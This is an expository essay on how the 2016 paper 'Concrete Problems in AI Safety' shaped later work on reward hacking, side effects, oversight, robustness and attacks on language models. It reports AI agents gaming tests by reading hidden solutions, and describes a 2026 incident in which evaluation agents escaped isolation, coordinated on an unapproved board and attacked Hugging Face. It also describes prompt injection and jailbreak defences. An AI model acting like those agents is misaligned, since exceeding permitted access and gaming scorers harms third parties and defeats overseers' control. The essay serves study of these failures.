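The public statements from 2016 mostly support the first reading. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. In the interview with Conn, Amodei traced his interest to his work on speech recognition, where systems did very well on clear recordings of unaccented speakers and terribly on accents or noise. When he looked for research on such failures, he found it scattered across areas that had little contact with one another. He had also read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.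 He found them thought-provoking but believed researchers should for now stick to the kinds of systems people were actually building.

There is circumstantial evidence for the second reading. Worry about superintelligence could embarrass a machine learning researcher in 2016. Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu had compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Conn reported that speakers at that summer's White House meetings on AI insisted on discussing only short-term issues. The authors also knew people who worried about catastrophe. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and the acknowledgements thank Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on existential risk, and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, alongside senior people at Google and OpenAI. The authors therefore had a reason to choose their words carefully, but the evidence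 doesn't establish that they chose them for that reason.

Within about two months of the paper's release, Amodei told Conn's listeners that the five problems, in a system more powerful than people, could lead to some of the scenarios that Bostrom describes. He called his disagreement with the people worried about such scenarios "more tactical". He wanted to work on problems where an experiment could show him he was wrong, and hoped the results would eventually shed light on the more distant ones. The interview suggests that he was not trying to hide a concern with superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence about the other five authors.

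The paper's technical content shows that the change went beyond vocabulary, because its requirements are weaker than those in work that is openly about superintelligence. Taylor (2016) and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a machine learning research agenda the same year. They wanted techniques that keep working as systems become more intelligent, and guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." Amodei and colleagues wanted only a model that often performs well on new data and can detect when it doesn't. They also gave little space to some subjects, such as whether an agent would let people shut it down. That question is central for anyone worried about losing control of AI, but it appears only in a parenthesis in the section on side effects. Critics could say that the change left out the hardest part of the original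 problem.

Critch and Krueger offer some support for the idea that researchers translated their concerns. In the preface to their 2020 report, they wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested that computer scientists were not used to writing about possible harms, and that the subject's roots in science fiction put some academics off. They also cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for the overlap between research on human survival and research on smaller problems, and called this overlap "a feature, not a bug" because it makes collaboration easier. Krueger had given detailed feedback on the 2016 paper, but he and Critch were describing pressures on a whole field and made no claim about what the six people who wrote the paper were thinking.

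In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, calls the paper an early step in alignment's partial shift towards a "more pragmatic and empirical approach", and names Amodei as one of the main people behind that shift. He also points to a 2014 discussion between Amodei and Yudkowsky, which shows that Amodei was engaging with these ideas well before the paper. But Ngo says Amodei wrote little about his views at the time, and bases most of his account of the period on Christiano's writings. He describes Schulman as sympathetic enough to safety to join the paper, but occupied mainly with reinforcement learning.

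Ngo argues that the shift led researchers to use safety to justify work that made AI more capable, and that the distinction between safety research and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. Some readers of his first retrospective, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), doubted that the alternatives were better. One asked how much AI would have advanced if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Another, who had contributed to the more abstract mathematical work that Ngo prefers, saw little connection between it and the AI systems now in development.

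In February 2026 Ngo had made a related argument about language in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026). He says that alignment researchers wasted time, and sometimes confused themselves, by recasting their ideas in terms that machine learning researchers would accept. He includes one of his own papers in this criticism, but grants that contact with machine learning researchers made alignment work more precise. The post does not mention "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so applying the criticism to that paper is an inference, and the criticism fits some parts of the paper better than others. The recasting probably lost little of the idea of reward hacking, since reward was already a standard concept in machine learning, but it lost more of the question of shutdown.

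The evidence points to a real change of method by a group that included people with long-term concerns. Amodei's own statements show that he held both views. It is plausible that the group chose its language to make such concerns respectable, but nobody has produced a statement from the authors confirming this. The language did win over some sceptics. Oren Etzioni, who had helped write "The First Law of Robotics" in 1994 and by 2016 was a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI, said of the authors, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

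### The problems in real deployments

A different criticism concerns the ordinary accidents that the paper was supposed to describe. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems (safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight) with real cases, most of them from the 2010s.

Raji and Dobbe used two fatal crashes to discuss safe exploration. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at a phone. The software had failed to identify the pedestrian. Uber's managers could review how their drivers behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in May 2016, Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky, and neither braked nor gave a warning.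 The driver could have taken over but did not. The NTSB named overreliance on automation as one of the causes. Raji and Dobbe concluded that the safety features mattered less than people's failure to use them.

Their examples of side effects are mostly harms that a company knew about or could have foreseen. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over the loss of privacy. Developers of face recognition collect millions of faces, and poorly paid workers label disturbing material. In such cases, a company's interests may conflict with other people's, so a theory that assumes the designer means well is of little use.

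On oversight, Raji and Dobbe discuss a tool based on IBM's Watson that was meant to advise doctors on cancer treatment. A Texas cancer centre had spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the tool learned from guidelines and journal articles, which Raji and Dobbe treat as a poor substitute for the real objective. They add that it could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers, because only four lung cancer patients appeared in the trial results. This second point is a weak explanation for why the project ended, because they date the drug's discovery to 2018, while a journal article in their reference list reported the centre's break with Watson in 2017.

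They concluded from these cases that accident research should pay more attention to everyday engineering mistakes, base its categories on real failures, and give the people affected a say in what counts as safe.

A defender of the paper can answer much of this criticism with its definition of an accident. The Netflix case and the treatment of workers fall outside that definition because the companies chose the practices that caused the harm. The definition does include implementation errors, and Amodei and colleagues wrote that their methods would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each system. Probably neither crash is an example of unsafe exploration, which in the paper means trying uncertain actions in order to learn from them. The Tesla crash looks more like distribution shift, a problem that Raji and Dobbe did not examine. The software could not interpret the scene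 and failed silently, the kind of failure that Amodei and colleagues most wanted to prevent.

The defence is weaker for Uber. Amodei and colleagues discussed human supervisors who have too many decisions to check, or too little time for each. They did not consider a supervisor who is looking at a phone, or an employer that hardly uses its monitoring system. A car that detected its own uncertainty could have alerted the driver, which might have saved the pedestrian's life. But Uber would still have had to build the alert, test it and make sure drivers responded, and none of the five problems covers that work.

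## The problems that became alignment research

Within about two years of the 2016 paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were treating three of its five problems (side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight) as part of alignment. The other two, safe exploration and distribution shift, stayed mostly within the literatures that already covered them.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a real case of reward hacking. They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, and assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet its score was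 on average 20% higher than that of human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains the result as a fault in reward shaping, which means paying an agent for intermediate steps to make learning easier. Such payments can change which behaviour is best unless they have a particular form. The designer gives every state s a value Φ(s), for example the distance covered towards the finish, and pays the agent

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

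for moving from s to s′. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the payments around a closed loop add up to zero, so a boat that circles earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners paid out again on every circuit. This repair works for a race because everyone knows what progress is. Nobody has such a function for cleaning an office or writing good software.

### Specification and robustness

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind turned this kind of failure into a set of tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). They built nine grid worlds of at most ten by ten cells, covering eight safety problems. Each world has a reward function R, which the agent sees, and a performance function R*, which the agent does not see and which scores what the designers actually want. They call a problem one of robustness if R and R* are the same and one of specification if they differ.

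The boat race environment is a specification problem. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, so it can earn as much by stepping back and forth over one tile as by completing laps. R* counts only net progress around the track. In another environment, the agent must cross a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode, but it can disable the stopping mechanism by taking a detour over a button. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1, so the detour increases the agent's expected reward. R* counts only episodes without an interruption, so disabling the mechanism doesn't improve the agent's score on R*.

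Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden performance functions. This was expected, since neither had a way to infer the hidden objective. Leike and colleagues granted that the test could look unfair, but replied that designers of real systems also leave things out of the reward.

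The robustness results are more informative because the agents had the right objective and still fell short of the best possible score. In one world, an agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to a prize of 50, but drinking makes it act randomly most of the time. Rainbow, as Leike and colleagues configured it, estimates the value of drinking as if it could act perfectly afterwards.

The split roughly matches what happened to the five problems of 2016. Specification problems became part of alignment research, while distribution shift and safe exploration remained part of robustness and control research. The division is imperfect because an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, a failure later called goal misgeneralization. Leike and colleagues also chose their problems with very powerful agents in mind. Along with side effects and reward hacking, they included the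 question of whether an agent lets people stop it, which Amodei and colleagues had mentioned only in passing. Another of their test environments checks whether an agent behaves differently without a supervisor, which they compared to Bostrom's "treacherous turn".

### Measuring side effects

The gridworld for side effects has a box that the agent may push out of its way, and R* deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The designers had to write this rule specifically for that box. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the gridworlds paper, and colleagues proposed a general measure called relative reachability, which penalises an agent for closing off states of the world that would otherwise have remained possible.

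The calculation begins with a baseline state b, which represents the world without the agent's interference. For every possible state s, the program asks whether the agent could reach s from b and whether it could reach s from the current state c. In the simplest version, Reach is 1 if it could and 0 if it could not. With N possible states, the penalty is the average loss:

penalty = (1/N) Σₛ max(0, Reach(b, s) − Reach(c, s))

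The agent then maximises its reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets how much caution the designer wants.

Suppose a robot can stand in two places and a vase can be whole or broken, giving four states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. With β = 10, breaking the vase loses the robot 5 points, so a detour that loses it 2 is the better choice. Walking from one place to the other brings no penalty, because the robot can walk back. The designer doesn't have to specify that vases matter, but the list of states must distinguish a whole vase from a broken one.

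Choosing a baseline is harder. Using the starting state brings back the problem Amodei and colleagues noticed. A robot in a sushi restaurant, for example, might take food off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since nobody can restore eaten sushi.

The baseline could instead be the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Leike and colleagues had already warned that an agent might then achieve its goal and restore the outcome that inaction would have produced. For example, a robot might earn a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have smashed it. The full version of relative reachability treats states as less reachable the longer they take to reach. After the rescue, the state in which the vase is smashed takes longer to reach than it would have without the robot, so the robot receives a small penalty until it puts the vase back on the belt.

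Alexander Turner proposed comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. But the same rule also removes the reason to make repairs that people want. If a robot opens a door on its way out, doing nothing leaves the door open, so the robot gains nothing by closing it. Any baseline includes a judgement about which consequences an agent should undo, and the measure was supposed to spare the designer from specifying such judgements.

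Turner's own measure, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for becoming either more or less able to achieve a set of other goals. This connects the vase example to the worry that a superintelligent agent would accumulate resources. Turner first presented the idea in 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers.

### From oversight to human preferences

Clark and Amodei had suggested that a very little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on the answers, assuming that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))), where r is the model's total reward for a clip. The agent then learned from the reward model, so people had to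 judge only a small fraction of its behaviour. Reward hacking still occurred with this method. One simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Around 2018 alignment researchers also proposed more ambitious ways to judge work that people cannot easily check, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that the engineering soon separated from those theories. Developers applied learning from preferences to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and then to ChatGPT.

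### Three ways to draw the border

In a 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. A system can still be aligned if it tries and fails because it misunderstands the operator or lacks some fact about the world, so many ordinary accidents are not alignment failures under this definition. The distinction matters in practice because greater ability tends to reduce such mistakes but can make a system with the wrong aim more dangerous.

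In the same year, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the DeepMind safety team divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The first two categories follow the gridworlds paper, and assurance means the ability to monitor and control a system while it runs. In 2019 the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that sorting harm into accidents and misuse drew attention to the last step in a chain of causes. They added a category, structure, for the ways technology and its surroundings shape each other, for instance when competition encourages companies to cut corners.

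Real cases do not always fit neatly. An update to the chatbot model GPT-4o is a useful test, along with the boat and the 2018 Uber crash. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 because it flattered users, and traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

| Case | Christiano | DeepMind | Zwetsloot and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Misaligned, if such a simple agent can be said to try | Specification | Accident, though a harmless one |
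| Uber crash | Outside alignment, since the software failed to identify the pedestrian | Robustness; also assurance, since nobody made sure the driver was watching | Accident; also structure, if commercial pressure weakened supervision |
| Flattering chatbot | Depends on who the operator is and whether users want flattery | Specification; also assurance, since testing did not stop the release | Accident; also structure, if competition for users influenced the reward |

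The Uber crash is the clearest accident of the three and has the least to do with alignment in Christiano's sense. The boat harmed nobody, but the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists it as an unintentional failure of AI system safety. Alignment and accident research therefore overlap most where someone has specified the wrong objective.

### Reward hacking in 2026

Language-model agents now write software that other programs test automatically, which gives the agents many opportunities to pass the tests without doing the job. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed a folder containing the solution and the hidden tests inside each of 89 programming tasks and recorded whether an agent read the files. Their instructions ranged from no warning, to a general request to avoid unintended solutions, to an explicit ban on reading the folder.

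| Model | No warning | General warning | Explicit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The figures without a warning probably make the agents' intent look worse than it was. Roth and colleagues write that a note in the folder told agents not to explore it, but the note they reproduce only describes the contents. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it. The results after a general warning are harder to excuse, and they matter more in practice because a developer can rarely identify a loophole in advance.

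Other benchmarks give very different numbers, so no single percentage describes how often a model hacks its reward. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78 to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models, with higher rates on harder versions of the tasks, even for models that had hardly cheated before.

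It is also unclear whether more capable models are more prone to reward hacking, as Amodei and colleagues had thought plausible. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's success on tests it can see and on hidden tests that combine the same features. Smaller models had larger gaps, but a model that programs poorly may fail the hidden tests without trying to cheat, so the gap mixes incompetence with reward hacking. A clearer case of reward hacking was one agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which had memorised the test inputs.

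### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software flaws. Agents meant to be isolated from the internet and from one another got around those restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a primary driver of the incident and uses the 2016 boat race to illustrate reward hacking.

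Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three work for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI systems, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents shared an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

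The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. Most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, which Wijk and colleagues consider a lesser motive, but on both accounts the agents were pursuing a score by means that defeated its purpose.

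Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI did not know it was hacking and "was just completing a task". A few agents refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a person. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

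The incident was an accident by Amodei and colleagues' definition. OpenAI did not intend the harm, but its design choices contributed to it. It gave agents impossible tasks without a safe way to stop, and earlier training had reinforced attempts to find hidden files and probe the system. It also ran the evaluation without protections it uses for customers. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. The missed warning resembles the supervision failures that Raji and Dobbe found in the Uber case, and it falls under assurance in DeepMind's scheme.

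The attack on Hugging Face was also misalignment in Christiano's sense, because the agents understood what the operator wanted and did something else. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but its instructions limited each agent to one particular flaw in one target, and agents noted that nobody had authorised the attack, so they were not making an honest mistake or merely obeying too eagerly.

It is less certain how much this supports the fears behind catastrophe-focused alignment. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 66 had a broader interest in obtaining infrastructure or credentials, which looks like the accumulation of resources that Bostrom and others predicted. But Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check those classifications closely. They found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, and their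 remit did not include whether the agents would have done worse harm. In later tests, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, which counts against the idea that the model pursues a fixed goal everywhere.

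OpenAI's remedies address both descriptions. OpenAI is isolating its test systems more strictly and clarifying who can stop a run, as a company might after any industrial accident. It is also training models with rewards for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. It does not list a general impact penalty like those Krakovna and Turner proposed.

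## Robustness to hostile and unfamiliar inputs

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when its inputs are unusual, changed or hostile. Security researchers mostly study hostile inputs, which an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Statisticians and vision researchers have a longer history of studying distribution shift, in which inputs come to differ from the training data without an attacker's involvement. People still disagree about how relevant either kind of work is to catastrophic risk.

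### Adversarial examples

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on attacks against machine learning systems back to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied how a few careful changes could get an email past a spam filter while keeping it readable. Spammers misspelt suspicious words and added harmless ones. In 2005 they began to put their text inside images, and once filters could read text in images, spammers covered it with random noise. Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field to 2014 and rediscover things that security researchers already knew.

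In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were trying to understand what image networks learn, not how to attack them. They took a picture that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to its pixels that would produce a particular wrong answer. They found such a change for every picture they tried, usually too small to see, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one test on handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but designed changes less than a tenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker may not need access to the network under attack.

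*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that adversarial examples exist even for very simple models. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.01 raises every input that has a positive weight by that amount and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the total, so together they add 1. If the total was −0.5, it is now 0.5, and the classifier's answer changes from "dog" to "cat".

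Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the total by only about 0.03. In general, if each of n inputs can change by up to ε and the weights have average size m, the total can shift by up to ε × m × n. An ordinary photograph has hundreds of thousands of inputs, so tiny changes can have a large combined effect.

Designers deliberately make neural networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues exploited this with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, then changes every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in that direction. With ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, a well-known network misclassified a panda as a gibbon.

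Linearity is probably only part of the explanation. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT altered training pictures so that a network would misclassify them, then relabelled them with the network's wrong answers. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still did far better than chance on ordinary pictures. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the right answer. Theorists are still working on the question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent contribution.

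### Training against the worst case

The obvious defence is to attack a model during training and teach it the right answers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as one optimisation problem. With θ for the model's parameters, S for the set of changes an attacker may make, and δ for one of those changes, the developer wants

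min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each example, the attacker looks for the permitted change that maximizes the model's loss. The developer looks for parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In most experiments, S, the set of permitted changes, allows each pixel to change by at most ε.

The training program starts from a random point within the budget and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If a pixel goes beyond the budget, the program moves it back to the limit. After several steps, it trains the model on the altered picture with the original label, then attacks the updated model with the next pictures. This multiplies the computation needed for training, because every update requires a new attack.

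For the linear classifier, a formula gives the effect of the worst change without a search. That change reduces the correct answer's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is 1 in the example above. The classifier therefore answers correctly under every permitted attack if the correct answer initially leads by more than 1, and adversarial training helps achieve this by shrinking weights that contribute little. Nobody has such a formula for a large neural network. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that it kept reaching similar losses. They took this as evidence that other attacks of the same type would not do much better, but it does not prove this.

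Mądry and colleagues' best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the figure was 46% when attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from about 95% to 87%. They thought these results put secure neural networks within reach.

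Most other defences from this period failed soon after publication. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, blamed poor testing. Researchers would try existing attacks on a new defence and stop when those attacks failed, although an attacker who knew how the defence worked could often adapt to it. Some defences hid the information that the usual attacks relied on but did not remove the adversarial examples.

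Random tests can miss rare failures that an adaptive attacker could find. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Carlini, Goodfellow, Mądry and colleagues saw this as a reason to study attacks even where nobody intends one, because a system that a determined attacker cannot break is unlikely to break by accident.

By 2024, a group led by Brian Bartoldson at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had raised the best result on CIFAR-10 with the same budget to about 74%. The group estimated that results would level off near 90% with further scaling, partly because some attacks change a picture so much that people also misclassify it. This progress is slow given that the pictures are tiny, there are only ten possible answers, and the attacker is tightly restricted.

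### Why reweighting breaks down

Distribution shift has no attacker, so a developer might hope to correct for it statistically. The weighting method that Amodei and colleagues reviewed assumes covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. It weights each training example by w(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the input density in training and p₁ is the density after the shift. These weights average 1 over the training data, but a few can be very large.

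As a rule of thumb, n weighted examples are about as informative as n/E[w²] examples from the new distribution, where E[w²] is the average of w². For the office robot, pets make up 1% of the training pictures and 20% of what the robot sees, so E[w²] is about 4.6. Its 10,000 training pictures are therefore about as informative as roughly 2,150 pictures from the new distribution, which is a tolerable loss.

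Larger shifts are much worse. If a measurement follows a bell curve in training and the same curve moved by m standard deviations in use, E[w²] equals e^(m²). This is 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation, 55 for two and about 8,100 for three, which makes a million examples equivalent to about 120. Small shifts in several independent measurements also compound, because their values of E[w²] multiply. If 20 such measurements each move by one standard deviation, E[w²] is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and a million examples are equivalent to less than one. The variance can even be infinite, for example when both distributions are bell curves and the one in use has at least twice the variance of the one in training.

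Amodei and colleagues discussed several alternatives that assume less. One was to train on many distributions and hope that a model that handles all of them will also handle a new one. One of the six researchers had seen this approach succeed in speech recognition. It has little theoretical support, but it proved the most successful in practice.

### Benchmarks for distribution shift

In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C. They took the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. Developers were not supposed to train on the damaged pictures. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, misclassified 23.9% of the clean pictures, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, from 2012. ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on the damaged pictures, but the damage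 raised both networks' error rates by about the same amount, so the newer network was no better at withstanding it.

Synthetic damage is convenient but differs from the shifts that occur in real applications. WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, collected ten datasets of these real shifts. In one, a model trained to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals was right 93.2% of the time on new images from those hospitals and 70.3% of the time on images from another hospital. Other datasets involve animal photographs from new camera locations and satellite pictures of new countries. Koh and colleagues also tried training methods designed for such shifts, but these rarely beat ordinary training.

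Models that were more accurate on the original task also tended to be more accurate on shifted data. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many models on ordinary test data and on shifted versions of the same task. After a standard rescaling, the results often fell close to a straight line, so a developer could predict a model's accuracy under shift from its ordinary accuracy. Special robustness methods moved few models off the line. Exceptions included the tumour images in WILDS and some kinds of synthetic damage.

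OpenAI's CLIP, released in the same year, was well above the line. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and classified ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's examples. OpenAI compared it with ResNet-101, a conventional network with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
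| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects at odd angles | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs chosen because a similar network failed on them | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because the selection works against networks like ResNet-101, but the other rows are hard to dismiss. Alex Fang and colleagues later ran experiments and attributed most of CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training images. A model that has already seen many sketches isn't really facing a shift when tested on another one. A larger dataset brings p₀ closer to p₁, but it doesn't show how a model would handle something that isn't on the internet.

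### Language models and agents

Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. "Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress" (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. An attack on a classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces the wrong label. An attacker can type anything into a chatbot, and "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answer. That judge makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. Automatic searches for attacks also work less well on text than on pixels, and people still found better attacks than programs did.

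The attacker may also have more power. If a model is openly released, an attacker can retrain it to remove its safeguards. This attack would make no sense in the original image problem, because anyone can retrain a classifier to be wrong. Rando and colleagues therefore expected another decade of little meaningful progress. The version of their paper for a major machine learning conference in 2026 still describes even the small-perturbation problem as "largely unsolved". They argue from case studies and report no new measurements.

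In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 recently published defences for language models. They adapted their methods to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers who proposed most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the one by Rando and colleagues, so the two are not independent opinions, but others can repeat the tests.

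Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read while working for somebody else. In a public competition in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 simulated deployments. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Andy Zou and colleagues analysed the results and found that robustness correlated only weakly with a model's size or general ability. Developers have since replaced all these agents, so the rates may no longer hold.

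Defences outside the model have done better. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) are separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for a few dangerous subjects. In the company's automated tests, they reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge soon afterwards, one participant found a method that worked on all the test questions. A version that needs less computation, released in January 2026, refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These are the developer's own figures and apply only to the subjects the classifiers cover.

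CaMeL (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is closer to control engineering. One model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but cannot change the program, and ordinary code checks where each piece of information may go. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Like a shield in reinforcement learning, it offers a guarantee that holds even if an attack fools the model, but someone has to write the rules that the code enforces.

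### Optimisation as an attacker

The strongest reason to connect this research with catastrophe is that the attacker can be a model in training. A chatbot trained with a learned reward model searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, much as an attack program searches for pixel changes that make a classifier err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treated adversarial robustness as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it.

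Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in 2022. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The simplest method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The improvement in the true score followed the curve

d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers from where they started, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, although the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. The experiment relied on a simulated judge, so it tells us more about the shape of the problem than about when real training will go wrong.

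"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put reward hacking and distribution shift in separate categories, but the two can overlap when the reward model is learned. If the reward model gives a high score to a bad answer that is unlike anything in its training data, a chatbot trained to maximize that score has the wrong objective because the reward model is not robust.

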